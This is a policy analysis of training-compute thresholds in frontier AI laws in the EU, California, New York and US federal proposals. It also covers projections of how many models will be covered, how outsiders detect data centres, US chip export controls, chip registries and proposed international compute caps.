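The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. Unless that argument succeeds, the developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on grounds such as its benchmark results or number of users. These duties began in August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine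 developers in August 2026, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, went back to a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. A company that has trained or started training a model above this threshold is a "frontier developer". It must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

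Legislators narrowed SB 53 before passing it. Their changes included raising the revenue cutoff from $100 million, excluding models below the compute threshold and removing the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a developer (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). Changing the compute threshold now requires a new law, though state officials must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

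New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after she and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's law. It has the same compute threshold, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that both laws use revenue only to identify large developers. New York is stricter about how quickly developers must report an incident. They have 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, while California's deadlines depend on the incident's severity. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law too.

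### The federal proposals

Congress has three main proposals for regulating frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

The first version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from July, would determine whom it covers using the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as the state laws, plus tests of revenue and spending. The table is based on the bill and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

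| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, both over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; pay for a yearly outside audit |
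| Very large | Has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Give a licensed outside body continuous access to assess its safety work |

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, expects roughly five companies in the top tier. A company that broke the rules could owe up to $1 million per violation per day. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a frontier model for 90 days at a time after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

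Trahan has since revised the bill, and Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the July version with her, is not formally a sponsor of the new one. The July bill would have stopped states from adding their own transparency, auditing and incident-reporting rules for frontier developers, but the revision leaves stronger state laws in place. It may also have changed the coverage figures in the table.

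The sponsors of the other two proposals describe their targets more loosely. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In his announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, he describes the target as "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". That could mean a compute threshold, a capability test or a list of companies, and under a licensing law the choice determines who needs permission to release a model.

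The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) refers to "frontier models" and "frontier labs" without giving a figure for either. Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, hold companies to limits on the inputs they use to develop frontier models. The draft could therefore still lead to limits on training compute, which is an obvious input to restrict.

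### A fixed threshold catches more models every year

In May 2025 Epoch AI projected how many notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. It estimated the largest training run for each future year, then assumed that other models would be distributed below it roughly as in the past. Its central projection was about 30 models by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. For this, Epoch assumed that the largest runs would grow 4.6-fold a year and that by 2030 a company would spend $200 billion on the cluster for one run.

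Two other scenarios gave very different totals. If investment stalled after the clusters then under construction and only one or two companies kept up, there would be about 10 models by 2027 and 61 by 2030. If investors expected AI to automate much of the economy soon, there would be 80 by 2027 and 528 by 2030.

The count for January 2027 is probably closer to 10 than the central projection implied, since no known run has exceeded Grok 4's estimated compute since July 2025 and Anthropic says most of its 2026 models are at or under the line. But outsiders can't check this. When Epoch AI listed the models above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold in mid-2025, it found 33 and couldn't rule out another 22. Only two of the 33 had a central estimate above 10²⁶, and for one of them, Claude Opus 4, the plausible range ran from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores are too imprecise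 to show whether a model near the line is legally a frontier model, because they were off by a factor of 2.2 on average in tests on models with known compute.

These projections also don't count variants of a model separately. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, because R1 is V3 with further training. A developer in California, however, may have to produce a new report for each substantially modified version.

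Having 30 or even 200 covered models wouldn't necessarily overwhelm a regulator. In California, a developer with ten frontier models needs one safety plan and ten reports. The EU imposes heavier duties and its threshold is ten times lower, so its regulator's workload will grow sooner.

The falling price of crossing a threshold is a bigger problem. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million at current prices. If chip performance per dollar keeps growing 1.49-fold a year, the same run will cost about $28 million at the end of 2030. The cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run will fall from $14 million to less than $3 million, which many start-ups could afford.

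This supports part of David Sacks's objection to a safety bill that Anthropic drafted and that leaked in Washington in October. Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the bill treats models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier systems and would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Safety advocates had the opposite concern, that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

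In late November Sacks argued again that the proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP was too low. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the threshold about 100 times below the 10²⁷ FLOP it associates with leading models. That probably overstates the gap. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used at most ten times the proposed threshold, and the best guess for its largest released models is about 30 times. Sacks has a stronger argument about the future, since a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ will reach small companies within a few years unless the law also has a revenue or spending test.

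### Capable models below the threshold

The US threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP has missed leading models from the start. In early 2025, Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models available, would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model. Anthropic also said that the model had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and that future models would be much bigger (Mollick, quoted in Willison, 2025).

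California's and New York's laws cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic says most of its 2026 models still fall below that threshold, including some that advanced the state of the art. If Anthropic counts compute as the statutes do, these models aren't legally frontier models, and California doesn't require a transparency report when Anthropic releases them.

This gap would be more serious under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, because the Commerce Secretary's power to suspend a dangerous model applies only to frontier models. The Secretary couldn't use that power against a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, even if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

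But Anthropic is probably still covered as a company. A company becomes a frontier developer by training a single model above the threshold, and Anthropic's largest models probably used about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Its revenue is also far above $500 million, so California very likely requires it to publish a safety plan.

Anthropic's statement doesn't show which models are exempt either, because it names none and the company may count continued training differently from California. There is no good evidence that Anthropic kept its runs small to avoid regulation. It already publishes long safety reports on its models, so it would gain little by staying under California's threshold.

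If Kaplan is right that a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run, the more worrying implication is that a new company could build one of the world's best models without counting as a frontier developer in California or under the July FRONTIER Act. The revenue and spending tests wouldn't cover such a company, because they apply only to companies that have already crossed the compute threshold.

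The EU's threshold is better at picking out the models that matter. A model falls below it only if its training used less than a tenth of Anthropic's stated compute ceiling. Some small Claude models may fall below it, but the leading ones probably don't.

Reinforcement learning weakens thresholds in another way. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that some training FLOP contribute much more than others, which a total doesn't show. The reasoning training for OpenAI's o1 probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining, yet it greatly improved the model's reasoning. Suppose one developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining and 0.5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, while another uses 5 × 10²⁵ and 4.5 × 10²⁵. Both total 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the second model may well be much better at mathematics and programming.

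Epoch AI warned that this problem could grow as reinforcement learning takes a larger share of training. It could also shrink as the early gains that need little compute run out.

### One example under each rule

Suppose a company pretrains a model with 450 billion active parameters on 24 trillion tokens, which takes 6.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It then uses 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for reinforcement learning, bringing the total to 1.05 × 10²⁶. Finally, it has the model write 20 trillion tokens of text and trains a small model with 50 billion active parameters on them:

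**writing the text: 2 × 450 billion × 20 trillion = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP**

**training the small model: 6 × 50 billion × 20 trillion = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP**

In the EU, the large model is over the threshold after pretraining alone. The Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before a large run begins, so the company should have notified the Commission by then. Reinforcement learning adds to the same model's total. The small model's count excludes its parent's training but includes the compute used to write the text. That brings it to 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is also over the threshold. If the text were publicly accessible, the count would drop to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the threshold.

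In California, the large model crosses the threshold only when its reinforcement learning compute is included. The company can't use this to delay its duties, because the law already covers a developer that has started training and intends to pass 10²⁶. Whether the model crosses the threshold also depends on how regulators count reinforcement learning. If a quarter of the reinforcement learning compute is used to generate the model's attempts at tasks, excluding that quarter would reduce the total to 9.5 × 10²⁵, just under the threshold. The statute's phrase "computing for" reinforcement learning most naturally includes these attempts, but the statute doesn't say so explicitly.

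The small model is far below California's threshold, even counting the compute used to generate its training text. New York's legislature tried to close this gap in the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their training compute cost more than $5 million. The small model's training compute would cost about $8 million at current prices, so that version would have covered it. The amended law seems to follow California's definition instead, without the distillation clause.

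| Rule | Large model after pretraining | Large model after reinforcement learning | Small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (10²⁵) | Covered | Covered | Covered, unless the generated text is public |
| SB 53, and RAISE as amended (10²⁶) | Covered only if the company intends to pass 10²⁶ | Covered | Not covered |
| RAISE as passed in June 2025 (10²⁶) | Not covered | Covered | Covered, as a distilled model |
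| FRONTIER Act, July version (10²⁶) | Not covered on this total alone | Covered | Not covered |

Two companies could also split the work, with one pretraining a model and releasing it for anyone to download, and an unrelated company doing the reinforcement learning. The finished model would have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but neither company would have used that much itself. California's definition of a frontier developer requires the company to have used, or to intend to use, that much compute, so apparently neither would qualify. The Commission's guidelines, however, make a company that modifies a model responsible for the result if its changes take more than a third of the original training compute, and here they take over 60%.

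### Why use a threshold at all?

Compute's big advantage over most other measures is that a developer knows roughly how much a run will use before it starts, because someone has to reserve the chips. Regulators can therefore learn about a large model months before it exists, whereas they can't test its capabilities until it does.

A threshold is also easy to apply. A developer can calculate its total from records it already keeps, and one whose runs cost less than $10 million knows it is far below 10²⁶ operations. Most AI companies therefore don't need a lawyer to find out whether these laws apply to them. An inspector may also be able to check a compute figure against chip and power records, whereas a claim about a model's safety is much harder to check.

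*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues for using compute as a first filter. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and many capabilities, such as automated hacking, can be used for harm as well as good. The paper recommends that regulators update their thresholds and add other measures as the technology changes. The EU has largely done so, since its threshold only creates a presumption and the Commission can designate smaller models. The state laws have no comparable way to cover dangerous models below their thresholds.

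A rough measure like compute is easier to defend for transparency rules than for licences, because wrongly including a harmless model imposes little burden when the duties are light. If California's threshold catches such a model, the developer has to publish a report and take part in incident reporting. Under a licensing law such as the MONITOR Act, the same mistake could delay a harmless product for months, and a dangerous model below the threshold would escape the review the law was meant to provide.

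### Moving the threshold

Regulators could move a threshold as technology changes, but there are good arguments for both raising and lowering it. If the law is meant to cover only the largest models, the threshold should rise as the largest training runs grow. If it is meant to cover every model above some level of ability, the threshold should fall, because better methods let developers reach that level with less compute.

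The table shows how each approach would change a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028 if the largest runs grow fivefold a year, methods become three times as efficient each year and chips keep getting cheaper at the current rate.

| How the threshold moves | Threshold at end of 2028 | Compute for equal performance with today's methods | Cost of a run at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises with the largest runs | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 2.3 × 10²⁸ | $1.6 billion |
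| Stays fixed | 10²⁶ | 9 × 10²⁶ | $63 million |
| Falls as methods improve | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | $7 million |

With the rising threshold, a model could be as good as one trained today with 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, far more than any known run has used, and still be exempt. The falling threshold would cover companies that spend $7 million on a model. A fixed threshold has milder forms of both problems.

Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the regulator would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency when reviewing the threshold, but could only raise it, even though greater efficiency is usually a reason to lower it. The EU's law lets the Commission amend its threshold in either direction to keep up with the technology.

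A relative threshold could cover, for example, any model trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. It would rise automatically as the largest run grew, and would keep the number of covered models small. In Epoch AI's central projection, 11 new models would exceed that threshold in 2030, while a total of 235 models would have passed 10²⁶ FLOP by then.

A developer couldn't apply this threshold without knowing how large its rivals' runs were. If the largest is Grok 4's, the threshold is a tenth of that, or 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If a company has secretly completed a run of 1.3 × 10²⁷, the threshold is 1.3 × 10²⁶, and a model whose training compute falls between the two thresholds is exempt rather than covered. A regulator could solve this by collecting confidential figures and publishing the threshold each year. Like any rising threshold, it would still exempt more models over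 time, even though a model doesn't become less dangerous when someone else trains a larger one.

### Testing capabilities instead

A law could ignore compute and cover any model that shows dangerous abilities in tests, such as helping to make biological weapons or breaking into computer systems. This criterion is closest to what legislators care about. It would cover a small distilled model if it was dangerous and exempt a large one that wasn't.

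But a regulator can't thoroughly test every model, because that takes skilled people and a lot of computing, and training compute is one of the few ways to choose which models to test in advance. The results also depend on how hard the testers try. A model can fail a task in a simple test and succeed with better tools, more attempts or a little extra training. If showing an ability in a test brings legal duties, a developer has a reason not to look too hard for it. Outside testers would reduce that problem, and all three federal proposals rely on them, either from government or from licensed private organisations.

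Tests also become outdated. A benchmark that separated the strongest models from the rest two years ago may no longer do so, and agreeing on a new one takes time. Capability tests seem better suited to deciding what a developer must do about a model than to choosing which of thousands of models to examine.

### Covering companies instead of models

Revenue and research spending are easier to measure than a model's abilities, and a company can't change either by splitting a training run. A rule based on spending could cover everything a large developer makes, including models it never releases and small models distilled from large ones. It would also count spending on experiments, which training compute thresholds leave out.

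Revenue works badly as the only financial test because a company can train a frontier model before it earns much. A draft federal bill that circulated in June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls this gap the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence raised billions of dollars before it had a product.

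The July FRONTIER Act closes only part of this gap. Its lowest tier has no revenue test, so the basic duties apply to any company above the compute threshold. But the next tier covers only companies that meet both a revenue test and a spending test. A company that had spent $3 billion on AI development and sold nothing would need no safety framework and no audit. It would have to report critical incidents, but it would have to produce a transparency report only when it made a model available to others. Covering companies that meet either test would fix this.

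Spending tests have the opposite weakness to a low compute threshold, because they miss companies that do a lot with little money. By Denain and Wu's figures, Z.ai and MiniMax spend well under the $1 billion threshold, even with generous allowances for salaries. A training run that uses good methods can be very cheap, as Magic's was, though developing the methods costs more. A law that covered only the biggest spenders would apply to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, where new dangerous abilities are most likely to appear first, but not to the developers who reproduce those abilities for less money a year or two later.

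## Could a very large run be detected, or denied its chips?

To enforce a limit on training runs, a government has to detect runs that break it or keep developers from getting enough chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is a better target for both approaches than data or algorithms, for four reasons. Large clusters of chips are detectable, since they need big buildings, heavy cooling and a lot of electricity. Compute is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, while anyone can copy a published algorithm. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and look up their speeds. Its supply chain is also concentrated, with only one or a few companies at several of the hardest steps.

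The paper came out in February 2024, when a large AI cluster had tens of thousands of chips. The build-out since then has strengthened some of these properties and weakened others.

### How growth has changed the four properties

The largest sites are now much easier to detect. Sastry and colleagues cited an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s, which drew a little over 25 megawatts before cooling. New Carlisle has about 40 times as much power, more than the city of San Diego uses on average, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also found that the computing capacity of the largest known site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Sites this big take more than a year to build, so outsiders usually have some warning.

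However, a run of any fixed size gets harder to notice as chips improve, because it needs less power. In 8-bit arithmetic, a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 24 megawatts with H100s but less than 5 with NVIDIA's Rubin chips.

Current trends have mixed effects on whether a government can deny a developer chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so a government could stop one of their runs by ordering a few cloud companies to cut off access. But renting also lets a customer use chips in another country without importing them, which weakens controls that apply only at the border. Better training methods also let a developer do more with whatever chips it still has.

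Training runs have become harder to measure since 2024, though chips are still as easy to count. A run's total compute depends on the number format and on how regulators treat reinforcement learning, synthetic data and continued training. A regulator that knows exactly how many chips a company has can still disagree with the company about the size of a run.

Chip manufacturing is still very concentrated. The industry depends on TSMC and three memory makers, and it gets its most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, from a single Dutch company, ASML. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps have only one to three suppliers, while each of the sensitive goods in the nuclear trade has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

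Chip design has spread to more companies. NVIDIA had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics chips when Sastry and colleagues wrote. Epoch AI's sales database now also covers chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Huawei matters most here because American controls would not reach a Chinese supply chain.

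### How outsiders measure a data centre

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers find sites and estimate their capacity. They start from news reports, company announcements and permits, then buy satellite images of the area. An AI data centre can look like a warehouse from above, but it has rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation.

The most trustworthy way to estimate a site's power is from the number and type of its chips, but that information is hard to get. Without it, the researchers usually rely on the cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. They count the units, work out each one's capacity from its type and the size and number of its fans, and calculate:

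**IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as lights and power supplies. The number of chips is the IT power divided by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. If the chip type is undisclosed, Epoch AI infers it from what the owner was buying at the time.

The images of a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, showed seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI counted 121 chillers at Colossus 2 in September 2025, enough for about 200 megawatts. SpaceX's stock-market filing later gave a figure of 210 megawatts for the first 110,000 GB200 processors there.

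Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its cooling model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. The researchers had adjusted the model using some of the same data, so this is not a fully independent test. They estimate that 80% of their IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site they put at 1 gigawatt would usually have between 0.7 and 1.4 gigawatts. Larger errors happen when they misidentify the equipment. They first put a building at Microsoft's Wisconsin site at an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts because they mistook one kind of cooler for another.

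Satellite images also help check what companies say. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared announcements with images for Colossus 1 in Memphis and a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and found inconsistencies at both. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so a small organisation can afford such checks.

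The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz were more sceptical in late 2024, arguing that images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they use. Epoch AI's results suggest they were too pessimistic about power but largely right about chips. Its best estimates of computing capacity, such as the one for Colossus 2, rely partly on the owner's disclosures, which a government building in secret would not make.

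Epoch AI says its database covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute when it launched in late 2025. By 3 December 2026 it covered about 46%, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. Much of the rest is probably in sites under 100 megawatts, which are less likely to make the news, and in places with fewer public records. Some standard Amazon buildings show no obvious cooling equipment from outside but can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. About 49,000 Trainium2 chips would be enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

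Governments could detect large runs better than Epoch AI can, because they can also demand electricity records, inspect sites and use their intelligence agencies. But most of the companies Epoch AI watches aren't trying to hide, and nobody has publicly tested these methods against a developer that was.

### What the images can't show

Satellite images can't show whether a site is training a model or serving customers, because both can use the same chips and cooling and about the same power. Often the images also don't show who is using the chips, or how the users of a shared site such as Colossus 2 divide them.

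Electricity records might help reveal a large training run. In a synchronised run, thousands of chips start and stop together, and Meta reported that this caused power swings of tens of megawatts when it trained Llama 3.1. The power used to serve customers tends to rise and fall more gradually over the day. But only the operator and perhaps its power company can see these patterns, and they would be hard to interpret at a site that trains models and serves customers at the same time.

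A company's total capacity only sets an upper limit on the size of its largest run. This is why outside analysts could have reasonable estimates of Anthropic's total capacity in 2026 and still be unsure of the size of its training runs by a factor of four or more.

To find out what chips are doing, someone has to look inside the data centre or get reliable records from it. Sastry and colleagues suggest that cloud companies report very large jobs, and that researchers develop ways to check a workload without revealing the customer's data or code. They warn that such monitoring could threaten privacy and leak commercial secrets.

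### Watching the frontier and enforcing a low cap

How easily a run could be detected or denied chips depends on its size. The table compares three 90-day runs in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation. Power is for NVIDIA's GB200 chips, and cost is at $2 per H100-hour. The last column assumes that chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, which would bring the total sold to about 300 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028.

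| Training run | H100-equivalents | Power | Cost | Share of chips sold by end of 2025 | Share of chips sold by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 3.25 million | 2.7 GW | $14 billion | 16% | 1.1% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,500 | 27 MW | $140 million | 0.16% | 0.01% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 325 | 0.27 MW | $1.4 million | 0.002% | 0.0001% |

A run of 10²⁸ FLOP would need more than twice the chips at Colossus 2. None of the five leading developers had that many in total at the end of 2025. In 8-bit arithmetic the run would need half as many chips, still slightly more than Colossus 2 has. A developer could link several sites, but those would probably be large sites that observers already know about. A regulator could therefore list the few companies capable of such a run and ask each what it was doing. If an estimate of a site's power were off by a factor of 1.4, the list would rarely change.

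A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP is much harder to enforce. The roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would make more than 600 clusters large enough for a run of that size, and Epoch AI estimates that at least half of the chips in operation were outside the five leading developers. Each cluster would need less than a third of the 100 megawatts below which Epoch AI's coverage becomes patchy. Even if the world had only 12 million working chips, Epoch AI's low estimate for 2025, the half missing from its database would be enough for about 200 of these runs at once.

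Small gaps in the records would matter too. If a regulator had lost track of 1% of the chips sold by the end of 2025, or 200,000 H100-equivalents, those chips could complete six runs of 10²⁶ FLOP every 90 days. At the end of 2028, 1% would be 3 million H100-equivalents, nearly enough for a run of 10²⁸ FLOP in the same time. The records would have to become more accurate every year to keep the amount of untracked compute from growing.

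Besides chips, a secret project would need skilled researchers, data and a lot of money, and any of the people involved might report it. That makes a hidden run by a well-known company unlikely, but this reasoning applies less to a government-backed project.

### Export controls

The main attempt to deny chips is the American effort against China, which began in October 2022. The rules have both tightened and loosened since then. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system in January 2025, and the Trump administration declined to enforce it four months later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell NVIDIA's H200 and similar chips to China, and it now decides case by case, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's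 *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

In May, however, the department issued guidance confirming that companies need a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese-owned firm, even one outside China (Tolomia, 2026). It said this had been the rule since 2023. Sellers had asked about it after the department stopped enforcing the worldwide system (Holland & Knight, 2026).

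That still left Chinese companies free to rent chips. A rule in force since 19 November aims to close this gap. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips if the seller knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with the existing controls on shipments.

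The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 in 8-bit arithmetic scores:

**1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800**

The limit is therefore about 760 H100s. Rubin chips score 140,000 each, so 86 of them would exceed the limit. In 90 days, 760 H100s could do a run of about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, and a run of 10²⁶ would take them more than ten years. Data centres that work as one system count together towards the limit, and the rule also applies if an owner changes a site's use after buying the chips. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until mid-February to get a licence.

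The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass the chips on. American companies are exempt. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, expects far closer scrutiny of sales to foreign data centres.

The department didn't say how much computing Chinese companies were renting abroad, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026), so outsiders can't yet calculate how much the rule will take away. But The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to computing rented abroad.

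### How well have the controls worked?

Some chips reach China despite the rules, though nobody knows how many. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in during 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, they would be enough for four training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once.

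The Information gives a larger figure, alleging that personal ties of NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, enabled more than $7 billion of chip sales to China. At about $31,000 each, $7 billion would buy some 220,000 H100s. A chip sale to China isn't necessarily illegal. Huang told a Senate hearing on 3 December that NVIDIA had complied with the controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company. Huang also testified that he now believes people are smuggling computers that contain NVIDIA's chips, according to PBS News.

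The clearest measurement of China's own capacity is of a Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's Ascend chips. In November Epoch AI estimated that it had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. That is between 80,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, depending on which recent figure for Colossus 2 Epoch AI used. The site is far too small for a run of 10²⁸ FLOP. But if its chips worked as efficiently as H100s, it could complete a run of 2.5 to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, which is about the best current guess for the compute used to train Anthropic's largest released models.

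Chinese developers such as Z.ai and MiniMax have also spent far less on research compute than OpenAI. Export controls are probably one reason, but these companies also have less revenue and fewer investors, so the gap alone doesn't show how much the controls contributed to it.

So the controls seem to have kept Chinese developers from building at the largest scale, but not from competing. They give the United States a fairly short lead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if American companies stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Denying chips to a rival also gives it a strong reason to make its own, which Sastry and colleagues listed among the risks of the whole approach.

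### Registering chips and checking where they are

A government could detect smuggling and secret clusters more easily if it knew where every advanced chip was. Belfield describes how a chip registry could develop. Manufacturers would give each chip a unique identity, and every sale would be recorded. Auditors would then visit data centres and check that a random selection of chips was in the registered locations. Later chips could have security features that report tampering or location.

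Random checks work well against large diversions. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and someone has moved 32,500 of them, enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP if they are H100s. Each check has a 3.25% chance of landing on a missing chip, so the chance of finding at least one in 100 checks is:

**1 − 0.9675¹⁰⁰ ≈ 96%**

If only 325 chips were missing, enough for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, 100 checks would find one about 3% of the time. Auditors would need roughly 10,000 checks to be equally confident.

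Location checks could replace some of the visits. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is probably no more than 1,000 kilometres away. This can distinguish Singapore from Shanghai but not one building from the next. Senator Tom Cotton proposed requiring location checks on exported chips in the Chip Security Act of May 2025. NVIDIA has argued strongly against the more drastic idea of building remote "kill switches" into chips, saying hackers could exploit them.

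Because the stock of AI chips is growing, a registry would cover most of the world's AI compute within two years of starting. If registration began in January 2027, around 50 million H100-equivalents would already have been sold, but these would make up only a sixth of the total by the end of 2028. The unregistered chips would still be a serious problem for a low cap, since they could make up about 1,500 clusters large enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

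A regulator also can't learn from a registry what the chips are doing. Belfield describes a partial solution in which an auditor sends chips a cryptographic puzzle at random times. A chip being used for an undeclared training run may not solve the puzzle in time. The auditor learns whether the chip was in use, but nothing about the customer's work.

Belfield's larger proposal is a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries could import the best chips only if an international agency had certified their rules for frontier AI. He says the case for the agreement would be much weaker if training methods improved greatly or developers could spread runs over many places. Methods have improved greatly since he wrote in 2024. He also assumed that frontier runs would soon cost billions of dollars, too much for start-ups, but most of Anthropic's 2026 models cost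 at most about $140 million each to train, at current rental prices.

### International caps

Other proposals would ban large runs. *Taking control* (2023) recommended a worldwide moratorium on training above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulation of somewhat smaller runs. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) drafted a treaty to put a cap into law.

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe. Its draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, would set these limits:

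| What the limit covers | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training below 10²² FLOP | Unrestricted |
| More than 16 H100-equivalents in one place | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

The ban would start at one hundredth of the compute thresholds set by American states. It would forbid anyone from repeating the training of DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP). Anyone can already download both models, and people could go on using existing models under the ban.

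The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could check the other independently. Member states would find existing chips through sales records, power consumption, intelligence and whistleblowers. They would then move the chips to declared sites, where inspectors would have continuous access at least until chips had reliable monitoring built in.

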